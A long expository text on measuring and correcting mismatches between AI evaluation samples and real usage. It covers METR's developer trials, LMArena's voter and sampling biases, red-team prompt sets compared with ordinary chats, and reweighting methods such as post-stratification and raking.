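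Some problems in the second trial make its time savings harder to interpret. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers also chose different work when they had AI, favouring tasks it does well. If someone uses AI to speed up a job that was hardly worth doing, the time saved overstates the benefit. METR's figure may therefore be a lower bound on the time saved but not on the value of the work.

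In February 2026 METR was still working on a new design. It was considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people would refuse or break the rules. It was also considering fixed tasks for everyone, which would stop developers from holding tasks back but require the researchers to choose tasks that represent real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI on everything or on nothing. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR also planned to use surveys and records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to give up AI but lack a randomly assigned comparison.

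### Who writes the questions on LMArena

The website LMArena ranks language models by visitors' votes. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors cannot favour a famous name. The random choice of models works much like the coin flip in METR's trials. It makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't affect who visits or what they ask.

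Chatbot Arena did not pay its users or require them to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's founders, says they expected the users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers". Outsiders cannot check this because the public data do not include voters' age, job or country. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) sought to compare groups of voters but could distinguish them only by the language of their prompts.

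The prompts are easier to study. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner in 79% of those cases, although the two answers often hardly differed. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's are in "strawberry", a popular trick question for language models.

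The topics matter because models rank differently from one topic to another. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company choosing a model to process spreadsheets would have learned little from the overall ranking.

The founders warned in 2024 that the prompts might not reflect commercial or specialised use. The size of the difference is harder to estimate because companies rarely publish their employees' prompts. A 30% share for programming could be too high for a hospital and too low for a software firm. A workplace prompt is also likely to come with a document or a long history, and the sender needs the answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, notes that visitors to such sites may write short, simple prompts to test the models rather than to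 get something done.

LMArena's own data suggest that people ask different things when they come to use a model than when they come to judge two. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these chats contain longer and harder prompts and more programming than the usual comparisons. But all of these people use a free comparison site, and a company's paying customers may differ from them.

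### Unequal sampling of the models

The site's operators also have to decide how often to show each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with data on two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

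They found that the highest daily sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google was 34%, about ten times the highest rate for developers such as the Allen Institute for AI. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of the data over the whole period and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose *weights* (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download together received 29.7%. They also found that the site had withdrawn 205 models without announcing it, though its official list of withdrawn models had only 47.

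Showing one model more often does not by itself raise its score. LMArena calculates scores with a Bradley–Terry model, in which

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B

Extra votes on model A narrow the margin of error around its score without biasing it, if the formula fits. But the formula gives each model a single score for all prompts, and models do better on some topics than others. If the site withdraws a model and the prompts then change, the old model's score still reflects the earlier prompts, while newer models are scored on the later ones.

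Extra votes can also help developers indirectly by giving them more examples of what visitors ask and prefer, which they can use in training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in one model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on the Arena-Hard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some companies also tested many unreleased versions on the site and published only one. Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score among them would be about two standard errors too high by luck alone.

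### LMArena's reply and later changes

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepted some of the paper's recommendations but rejected several of its findings. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed.

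LMArena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about the share of data from open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues report a share of 8.9% for fully open-source models only, and count models with downloadable weights separately. Together the two groups make up 38.6% of the data in their study, close to LMArena's number.

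LMArena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. Arena-Hard uses a language model to judge responses to a fixed set of 500 prompts, so a model that scores higher on it may not win more votes from people. LMArena also calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points to a score, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

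Collecting new votes removes the effect of luck on a model's score, but not an advantage that comes from appealing to LMArena's particular voters. The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was an example. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. A high score for such a version can accurately reflect what LMArena's voters prefer and still mislead someone who downloads the standard model.

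In September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, and marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from before the model's release. Two months later it added rankings for eight groups of occupations, including medicine and law. These rankings help readers with a particular use in mind, but the medical prompts were written by visitors to the site, who may not be doctors.

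Arena has counted votes from the converted chats since May 2026. These votes introduced new biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to its formula. It does not use converted chats in which the visitor declined to vote, so the new data still come only from people willing to give an opinion.

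Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that public models usually have the same chance of appearing, though new and leading ones have a higher chance. It says that scores are weighted so that they "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling rates. This weighting can correct for how often the site shows each model, but not for who visits the site. The number of votes, which Arena put at more than five million in February 2026, doesn't correct for that either.

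### The results stated for their own participants

The first METR trial found that access to the AI tools of early 2025 slowed down 16 experienced developers who had volunteered, and that they did not notice. They were working on tasks of about two hours in large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence that AI fails to help most developers, or that later systems would not help these 16. The tasks excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code, and were smaller than the developers' usual ones because the researchers had asked them to split anything longer than two hours.

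The second trial covers tasks that 57 developers were willing to risk doing without AI. The data are consistent with a considerable speedup, no effect or a small slowdown on those tasks. A manager could not use the 4% figure to predict how much time AI would save a team that already uses it for most of its work, because developers like that were the most likely to refuse to work without it.

LMArena's ranking shows which answers its visitors preferred on the prompts they wrote. The ranking is useful to a company planning a free chat service for a similar public, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, even for the same visitors. Jung and colleagues used two language models to check answers to mathematics questions with a definite solution. When only one of two competing answers was correct, visitors chose it 74% of the time.

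## Measuring how a sample differs and whether the difference matters

LMArena's voters probably differ from a company's employees, just as captured German soldiers differed from those who fought on. An analyst can measure the size of such a difference from descriptions of the cases alone, before anyone has graded them, but needs results to find out whether it changes the conclusion. A badly matched sample does no harm if results are the same everywhere, but even a sample that almost matches the target population can give the wrong answer if it leaves out a small group of cases that often fail.

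### Comparing the shares

The simplest way to measure the difference is to tabulate each stratum's share of the target population beside its share of the sample. The developer of the invented assistant can estimate the traffic shares from the logs of an earlier version. The table below omits the tool-using tasks, which the test did not cover, and rescales the other traffic shares to total 100%.

| Stratum | Share of covered traffic | Share of the test | Difference, in points |
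|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 22.2% | 70% | +47.8 |
| Writing | 33.3% | 20% | −13.3 |
| Information questions | 44.4% | 10% | −34.4 |

To match the traffic, the developer would have to replace 478 of the 700 coding cases with writing tasks and information questions.

Analysts who compare many samples often want a single number, and a common choice is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. With p and q again standing for a stratum's shares, here of the covered traffic and the test, and m for their average,

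distance = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

The distance is 0 if all the shares agree and 1 if the two sets have no stratum in common. In the running example the two sums are 0.188 and 0.194, which average 0.191, so the distance is √0.191, or about 0.44. Some software uses natural logarithms, which would give 0.36 for the same shares, so a published distance should come with the base of the logarithm.

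If the developer adds the tool-using tasks as a fourth stratum, the distance rises only from 0.44 to 0.48, even though the test provides no evidence about these tasks, which make up a tenth of the traffic. A reader who sees only the distance could miss this gap, which is obvious in the table of shares.

Both measurements depend on the labels, and a reader could not tell from a row for "information questions" that the test's cases came from a quiz collection. The names of tests are even less reliable as labels. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject. People use both Chatbot Arena and MMLU to summarise a model's general ability, but humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena and more than half of those in MMLU. In MMLU's Korean counterpart, 76.1% of the questions are on science, technology and mathematics,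 so a model that scores lower on the Korean test than on the English one may be weaker in the language or in the subjects. A language model assigned the paper's subject labels, which are also imperfect and matched the reference labels in 87% of the cases checked.

### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

An analyst who doesn't know which labels matter can train a classifier to find differences, as *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes. The analyst takes equal numbers of sample cases and target cases, marks each with its origin, and shuffles them together. The classifier learns from one part of the mixture to predict each case's origin, and the analyst measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same population, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of √(1/(4n)) for n held-out cases. With 1,000 held-out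 cases, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 53% would rarely arise by chance.

In the running example, a classifier that learned only the type of task would assign every coding case to the test and everything else to the traffic. It would correctly classify 70% of the test cases and 77.8% of the covered traffic, or 73.9% overall. That is 23.9 points above 50%, half of the 47.8-point difference in the table of shares.

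A classifier that uses the full text may do better, and the analyst can then read the cases it assigned most confidently to each group. If one group contains short quiz questions and the other contains long questions with attached documents, the analyst has found an attribute that nobody had recorded.

High accuracy does not show that the sample is misleading. If every stored test case ends with the same formatting instruction, a classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly even if the instruction has no effect on failures. Accuracy near 50% does not prove that the sets match, because the test can miss small or rare differences. Suppose the sample lacks a type of request that makes up 1% of the traffic but otherwise matches the traffic. The best possible classifier would be right 50.5% of the time, and an analyst would need about 62,000 held-out cases for an 80% chance of detecting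 the difference. If the assistant always failed at these requests, leaving them out would lower the estimated failure rate by about a percentage point.

Experts disagree about how sensitive the method is. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a neural network that could reliably separate conference papers from different fields of machine learning, with fewer than 400 held-out papers in each comparison. But Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detected differences less often than statistical tests designed to compare samples. One possible reason is that accuracy ignores how confident the classifier was in each guess. The results are compatible, since papers from different fields use very different words and so are easy to tell apart. An analyst who expects a subtler difference should also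 use a test designed to compare samples.

### A benchmark drawn from a company's own traffic

An evaluator with access to real traffic may still not want a sample that matches it exactly. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov et al., 2026) describes how T-Tech built a benchmark for a language model that serves more than 200 of its internal applications. The benchmark is a selection from about 100,000 queries, one month's worth. Many of these queries differed only in the number, name or passage of text that an application had inserted into a template, so a random sample would contain many near-duplicates.

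The researchers measured variety as the average difference in wording between pairs of selected queries. They measured representativeness by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the selection and the 100,000 queries on several attributes.

| Method of selection | Variety | Distance by model queried | Distance by length | Distance by application | Distance by type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
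| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Most dissimilar query next | 0.944 | 0.403 | 0.295 | 0.683 | 0.019 |
| Template-based | 0.953 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.281 | 0.015 |

Repeatedly adding the query least similar to those already chosen produced a varied sample but badly distorted each application's share of it. The template-based method masks the parts of a query that vary, then groups queries that are nearly identical after masking. It picks dissimilar queries from each group, in numbers proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a template with 10,000 queries gets ten times as many places as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many.

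Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that this method improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. That conclusion is fair for types of task but less so for applications, where the distance is 0.281. This is at least as large as the distance between a 50-to-50 split of two applications and an 81-to-19 split. Whether this matters depends on how much the model's performance varies between applications, which the distance doesn't measure.

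Filtering after selection can also undo a good match. For a separate test of requests in which the model calls other software, the researchers matched the sample to the traffic by subject area, number of tools and two features of the dialogue. They then dropped about 28% of the sampled examples, either because annotators could not agree on acceptable answers or because the answers were entirely free text. In a test of instruction following, only about a third of the sampled queries passed the automatic checks. An evaluator should therefore measure the sample's distance from the traffic again after filtering.

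The target population can change too. When the researchers classified a second batch of queries from a different period, no task type's share had shifted by more than three percentage points, but a shift of that size is large for a small stratum. Information extraction rose from 7.7% to 10.7% of queries, an increase of about two-fifths.

### Red-team prompts and ordinary chat

Safety evaluators often use *red-team* prompts, which are requests written to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public red-team collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a large collection of chats. She measured similarity by the prompts' words and by a neural network's representation of their meaning.

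| Comparison | Similarity by words | Similarity by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Red-team prompts with ordinary chats | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The red-team prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary chats, and two other distance measures also separated the two groups. A useful baseline would be the similarity of ordinary chats to one another, which could also be as low as 0.05 because people ask about so many things.

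Kaur also describes the two collections as covering a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. Her distances only partly support this, because the collections are about as far from each other as from ordinary chat.

Kaur warns that a released model receives deliberate attacks as well as ordinary use. A red-team collection may closely resemble those attacks while looking nothing like ordinary use, as its designers intend. Testing this would require a large collection of real attacks, and she knows of none that is public. Her measurements therefore show that the collections do not represent ordinary use, but not whether they represent real attacks.

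If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the usual calculation puts its harmful-answer rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. Kaur points out that a model can give no harmful answers in the test and still have a high rate in use if harmful answers arise mostly from a kind of request that is common in use but almost absent from the test.

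### The LENS study

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how differences in requests relate to differences in results. Its method, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million requests from people who let researchers use their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers kept only the opening requests in English and divided them three ways, into twelve blocks by date (which they call months), eight groups of users by how early they joined and how often they wrote, and nine groups by location. They then trained small language models on the requests from one slice and tested them on another. For each test, they also trained a "local" model on other requests from the test slice. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of the two models gave the better answer. The study covers 81 trained models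 and 192 pairings of training and test slices.

The table's similarity score, MAUVE, approaches 1 when two sets contain the same kinds of text in the same proportions. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against one another.

| Slices divided by | Similarity | Outside model lost | Outside model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
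| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Averaged over all the pairings, the outside model lost 73% of the comparisons. This percentage doesn't measure how much worse its answers were, because a judge can prefer one answer by a little or a lot. Even two equally good models would each lose some comparisons. Across months, the outside model's loss rate was only seven percentage points higher than its win rate.

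A larger difference in requests did not always go with a larger loss. User groups resembled one another more than months did, yet the outside model did worse than the local model almost twice as often between user groups. The design may explain part of this. In the month comparisons, the local model trained on requests from every month up to the test month, including those used to train the outside model. For user groups and locations, the local model trained only on requests from the test group. Frequent users also tended to send the same template repeatedly, so some local models may have trained on near-copies of the test requests.

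Within each way of dividing the data, losses followed the difference between samples more closely. They tended to grow as more months separated the training requests from the test. Tokyo and California were unusually similar for a pair of locations, with a score of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's requests lost 77% of the time in California, compared with an average of 88% for all locations.

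The study is good evidence that real user groups' requests differ enough to affect small models trained on one group. It does not measure how much a large general-purpose model's evaluation score would change if the evaluator tested it on the wrong group. Measuring this change requires the model's results in each stratum.

### How much results vary between strata

An analyst with results can calculate an upper limit on composition bias. The test has 47.8% of its cases in the wrong strata, and moving a case to another stratum changes its expected failure rate by at most the gap between the highest and lowest rates. For the assistant this gap is 8 points, from 2% in coding to 10% in information questions. The bias is therefore at most 0.478 × 8, or 3.8 points, and for the covered traffic it is 3.2 points. If the rates had ranged only from 4% to 6%, the composition bias of the same test would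 have been at most one point.

The spread that matters is in the quantity the conclusion depends on, which for a choice between two models is the gap between their scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compares 15 openly available models on nearly 33,000 English questions. Of the model pairs, 29.5% changed order between science and the art and sports category. Among pairs whose overall scores were within five points, the typical difference was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within a subject. Chance accounts for some of the changes in order, since very similar models can swap places on any new set of questions.

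Jung and colleagues looked for such strata in LMArena's votes by comparing each prompt category's model ranking with the overall ranking. A language model analyzed the votes and attributed the Claude models' high ranking in data processing to their precision with structured data. Prompts that call for such precision are rare on the site, so this strength barely affected the overall ranking.

### A ranking that reverses

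Like the second assistant earlier, a model can beat another on the developer's test but do worse on the traffic. In the table below, Model B is the assistant described so far, and Model A is a possible replacement that is better at coding but worse at the other covered tasks.

| Stratum | Model A | Model B | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 2% | −1 |
| Writing | 6% | 5% | +1 |
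| Information questions | 13% | 10% | +3 |
| Average over the test | 3.2% | 3.4% | −0.2 |
| Average over covered traffic | 8.0% | 6.6% | +1.4 |

A would come out ahead only if coding made up more than about 68% of the covered requests, assuming the ratio of writing requests to information questions stays the same as in the traffic. The developer can rule that out even if its logs are not very accurate.

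The developer could have noticed the problem without any logs, by leaving out one stratum at a time and recalculating the averages.

| Stratum left out | A on the test | B on the test | A on covered traffic | B on covered traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Writing | 2.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Information questions | 2.1% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

On the test, A's lead disappears without the coding cases. On the covered traffic, B stays ahead whichever stratum the developer removes, although its lead falls to 0.2 points without the information questions. The check cannot show what would happen with tool-using tasks, because there are none to leave out.

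The table treats the failure rates as exact. If the models fail independently, the standard error of B's lead on the covered traffic is about two points, which is larger than the lead itself, because the sample has only 100 information questions. The developer should test more information questions before choosing.

T-Tech's adapted model beat a model about seven times larger by 69.6 to 65.8 on the benchmark drawn from company traffic, but lost to it by 96.9 to 93.9 on a public Russian test of difficult chat requests. The make-up of the tests explains only part of this reversal, because T-Tech had trained its model partly on company requests. A version trained without those requests scored 66.8 on the company benchmark, one point ahead of the larger model.

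When a test has a few large groups, an analyst can also vary all of their shares at once. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for SWE-bench, a programming test built from 12 Python repositories. It repeatedly gives each repository a random weight, which applies to all of that repository's tasks, and ranks the models again. In some versions of SWE-bench, this changes which models belong in the leading group. Twelve repositories are too few for reliable probabilities, and the paper treats the result as a stress test. A buyer can still learn that a model's lead may depend on which projects the test includes.

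### Checking the sample against a known total

A sample can match the target population on every recorded attribute and still differ on one that nobody recorded. One way to look for such a difference is to use the sample to estimate a quantity already known for the whole population. The vaccination surveys of 2021 failed this check when researchers compared their estimates with the official count of doses.

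Elections provide the same opportunity. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (Hartman and Huang, 2022) examines two state polls from October 2020. It weights the respondents to match voters in age, gender, race, education, party and religion. The table gives the Democratic lead over the Republicans in percentage points.

| State | Respondents | Before weighting | After weighting | Election result |
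|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 770 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| North Carolina | 619 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

Weighting brought both polls closer to the result. The remaining errors, 1.8 and 1.0 points, are smaller than the standard errors of about 2.6 points, so they could reflect a small remaining bias or just chance. Hartman and Huang took their description of the voters from another large survey, which had the Democrats 5.1 points behind in North Carolina. That estimate was further from the result than the unweighted poll's, so the data that describe a target population need checking too.

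Before release, the developer of the assistant has no known failure rate to check against, but can compare the test cases with the logs on other measures, such as request length. Suppose requests in the covered traffic average 180 words, while the test cases average 60 after weighting by type of task. The test evidently lacks something that users are sending, even though the weighting has matched the types of task. A close match in length would be less informative, because length may not affect how often requests fail, and the test cases may differ from the traffic in some other way that does.

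Polls can remain biased after pollsters correct a known fault. One of the main causes of the polling errors in 2016 was that some polls did not weight by education, or did not account for how education combined with race. Many polls weighted by education afterwards, but according to Hartman and Huang, the national polls of 2020 were among the most biased in 40 years, and the faults of 2016 did not explain why. The likely cause was a difference between respondents and other voters that the pollsters had not measured.

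### How strong an unrecorded difference would have to be

An analyst who cannot rule out such a difference can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is easiest when the attribute is recorded in the sample but not in the target population. Suppose 20 of the developer's 100 information questions came with a document, but the logs do not record which requests have one.

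| Information questions | Cases in the test | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a document | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| With a document | 20 | 1 | 3 |

Model A is 6.25 points worse than B on information questions without a document and 10 points better on those with one. If a share x of users' information questions come with a document, A's disadvantage on information questions overall is 6.25 − 16.25x points. Coding and writing together give B a small advantage, so A overtakes B on the covered traffic only when its advantage on information questions exceeds a quarter of a point, which happens when x is above 40%. The developer therefore only needs to know whether the share could plausibly be twice the 20% in the test. The 10-point advantage is very uncertain because it comes from just 20 cases.

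For an attribute that is missing from both the sample and the logs, Hartman and Huang use a formula for the bias in a weighted average. They compare the weights an analyst used with the ideal weights, which would also take the unrecorded attribute into account. In slightly simplified notation,

bias = c × S × √(u/(1 − u))

S is the standard deviation of the outcome times the standard deviation of the weights, and the analyst can calculate both from the sample. The other two quantities are unknown: u is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from error in the actual weights, and c is the correlation between that error and the outcome. An unrecorded attribute causes a large bias only if it strongly affects both which cases entered the sample and how they turned out. It matters less the more the recorded attributes already account for it. Political interest, for example,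 affects who answers a poll, but weighting by age and education corrects for part of that effect.

Suppose the developer will delay the release if Model B's failure rate on the covered traffic is above 10%, which is 3.4 percentage points higher than the estimate. Here S is about 0.229. If u and c² are equal, both must reach about 14% to produce a bias that large. This shared value is called the *robustness value*.

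Fourteen per cent may look easy to reach, so Hartman and Huang recommend comparing unrecorded attributes with recorded ones. If the developer had ignored the type of task, c² would have been only about 2%, because most requests succeed whatever their type. An unrecorded attribute with the same c² would need a u of about 54% to push the failure rate above 10%. The developer can then ask whether any plausible attribute, such as request length or the user's experience, so strongly influenced which cases entered the test.

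*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) applies the same idea to an experiment whose result researchers want to extend to a wider population. The robustness value is 41%, and every recorded attribute is far too weak to cancel the estimated effect. This is reassuring if the researchers recorded the most important attributes, but if they recorded only what was convenient, an attribute they overlooked could be much stronger.

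The formula also assumes that every case in the target population had some chance of entering the sample. The tool-using tasks had no chance, so even a high robustness value for the covered traffic would be no evidence of how often the assistant fails at them.

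## Reweighting a narrow sample

An evaluator who knows how a sample's mix of cases differs from the target population's can often correct the average without grading new cases. The evaluator weights each case so that underrepresented groups count more and overrepresented groups count less. Weighting makes the average less precise, and it works only if the sampled cases in each group resemble the group's other cases.

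### Post-stratification step by step

The developer of the invented assistant has results for three types of task. These make up 22.2%, 33.3% and 44.4% of the traffic, excluding tool-using tasks. Dividing each type's share of this traffic by its share of the test gives the weight of each test case of that type.

| Stratum | Weight of one case | Cases | Weighted cases | Failures | Weighted failures |
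|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.222 / 0.70 = 0.32 | 700 | 222 | 14 | 4.4 |
| Writing | 0.333 / 0.20 = 1.67 | 200 | 333 | 10 | 16.7 |
| Information questions | 0.444 / 0.10 = 4.44 | 100 | 444 | 10 | 44.4 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 34 | 65.6 |

The weighted failures come to 65.6 in 1,000, so the estimate rises from 3.4% to 6.6%. It now depends heavily on a few answers. One more failure among the information questions would have raised the estimate by 0.44 percentage points, compared with only 0.03 for one more failure in coding.

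The standard error reflects this. With p for a stratum's share of the covered traffic, r for its failure rate and n for its number of cases,

standard error = √(Σ p² r(1 − r)/n)

This gives 1.43 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for the unweighted rate. The 100 information questions account for 86% of the variance (the square of the standard error).

The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula that estimates the loss of precision from the weights alone, so an evaluator can use it before grading anything:

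effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights in the example add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,601, so the effective sample size is about 384. The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every stratum. Here they vary most among the information questions, which also have the largest weights, so 384 is too high. A random sample would need only about 298 cases to have a standard error of 1.43 points.

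The 95% interval around the unweighted rate, 2.3% to 4.5%, excludes the corrected figure because it shows only how much the rate would vary across repeated samples with about 70% coding tasks. The interval around the weighted estimate is wider, from 3.7% to 9.4%.

The difference between these two estimates is 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.1, so it could not easily be chance, even though their intervals overlap. Both estimates use the same answers, so an unlucky batch of information questions would raise both.

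Weighting is worthwhile when it removes more error than it adds. In this example, the unweighted rate would have had the smaller expected squared error if the composition bias had been below about 1.3 points. Some analysts compromise by capping the largest weights. A cap of 3 would lower the estimate to 6.0% and its standard error to 1.2 points. It would bring back about 0.6 of a point of bias, but the expected squared error would be slightly smaller than with the full weights.

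The method needs only the results for each stratum, so researchers can also apply it to old tests. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with Enigmata, a collection of puzzles. Corrections had changed the number of tasks in each puzzle family. To compare models trained on the original and corrected data, the researchers weighted the recorded accuracy on each original family by its number of tasks in the corrected version, leaving out crosswords. They call the comparison approximate because they did not run the older models on the corrected puzzles. The weights account for the new mix of families, but not for any change in difficulty from repairing the puzzles.

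### When there are too many strata

To post-stratify, an evaluator needs the target share of every stratum and enough cases in each. Three types of task, five languages and four lengths of request make 60 strata, many of which would have few or no cases. The logs may also give the share of each language and each type of task but not the share of each combination. The best alternative depends on what the evaluator knows.

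| What the evaluator has | Method to prefer |
|---|---|
| Target shares of all combinations of attributes, and enough cases in each | Post-stratification |
| Target shares of each attribute separately | Raking |
| Each case's chance of entering the sample, or records of the cases left out | Sampling-probability weights |
| A collection of target cases without useful labels, such as raw text | Classifier weights |
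| Target shares of all combinations, but few cases in many of them | Multilevel regression with post-stratification |

*Raking* adjusts the weights to match one attribute's totals at a time and repeats until all the totals match. Suppose 25% of the covered traffic is in languages other than English. The test has 35 coding cases, 20 writing cases and 20 information questions in other languages, which together make up 7.5% of all cases. Weighting by type of task raises this share to 13.3%. The developer then multiplies the weights of these cases by 1.875 and those of the English cases by 0.865. The language shares now match their targets, but information questions have risen to 47.4% of the weighted total, so the developer reweights by type of task again and then by language. After two full rounds, every share is within 0.2 percentage points of its target.

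Raking changes the totals but keeps the sample's relationship between the attributes. In the test, the odds of being in another language are 4.75 times as high for an information question as for a coding case, both before and after raking. If people who write in other languages actually mostly want help with code, all the totals will match but the combinations will still be wrong. This doesn't distort the estimated failure rate if language adds the same number of points to the failure rate in every type of task, but it does if, say, the assistant fails mainly at information questions in other languages.

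The main warning sign is that a few cases have much of the weight. The 20 information questions in other languages are 2% of the test, but after raking they have 16% of the total weight, and Kish's effective sample size falls from 384 to about 334. If the weights never settle, some combination needed to match the totals probably has no cases in the sample.

### Weights from the chance of being sampled

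A *sampling-probability weight* is one divided by a case's chance of entering the sample. A case with one chance in eight gets a weight of eight, so it can stand for eight cases.

The assistant's occasional users had 1,600 conversations with 144 failures, and its regular users had 2,400 with 120, so the overall failure rate was 6.6%. If a sample includes one in eight of the occasional users' conversations and half of the regular users', it has 200 conversations with 18 failures from the first group and 1,200 with 60 from the second, a failure rate of 5.6%. Weighting the first group by 8 and the second by 2 gives 144 + 120 = 264 failures out of 4,000 conversations, which is 6.6% again.

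The method is most reliable when the evaluator set each conversation's chance of entering the sample. Arena can correct for how often it shows each model because its own software controls this. Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate the chances, typically with a regression that uses recorded attributes to predict which conversations entered the sample. This requires records of the conversations that were not sampled. It also assumes that among conversations with the same recorded attributes, failures were as likely to enter the sample as successes.

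An estimated chance of being sampled that is close to zero is a bad sign, because a single conversation with a chance of one in 10,000 would count as 10,000 conversations. The evaluator should also check the weighted sample against known totals. If the weighted conversations in the example had come to 3,000 instead of 4,000, the estimated chances would have been wrong.

A classifier trained to tell test cases from traffic can also supply weights. Suppose the developer trains it on equal numbers of both. If it gives a test case probability a of coming from the traffic, the weight is the odds, a/(1 − a). A classifier that had learned only the type of task would give an information question a probability of 0.444/(0.444 + 0.10), or 0.816. The odds are 4.44, the same weight as before. But a classifier has the advantage that it can also use features of the text that nobody has labeled.

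But the probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1, where a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99. A classifier that separates the two sets almost perfectly is useless for weighting. For example, if it recognises every test case by a shared formatting instruction, the weights will depend on small, meaningless differences between probabilities close to zero, and the developer will have to remove the instruction and retrain the classifier.

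Classifier weights depend on an assumption that statisticians call *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of cases differs between the sample and the operation, but cases with the same description have the same results in both. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly in a method for estimating a model's score for a particular deployment. Variance depends on the square of each weight, so a case with a weight of 10 adds roughly a hundred times as much variance as a case with a weight of 1.

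### Multilevel regression and the Xbox polls

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* keeps the fine strata but does not rely on each stratum's own cases alone. A regression predicts every stratum's result from its attributes, and the evaluator then averages the results by the target shares. Where a stratum has few cases, the model pulls its observed rate towards the prediction, roughly as in

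adjusted rate = (n × observed rate + k × predicted rate) / (n + k)

Here k is the weight given to the prediction, measured in cases. The model estimates it from how much strata with similar attributes differ. If two of five writing requests in Korean failed, the observed rate is 40%. With a predicted rate of 10% and a k of 20, the adjusted rate is (2 + 2)/(5 + 20), or 16%.

In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues applied the method to a poll open to anyone on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. They collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

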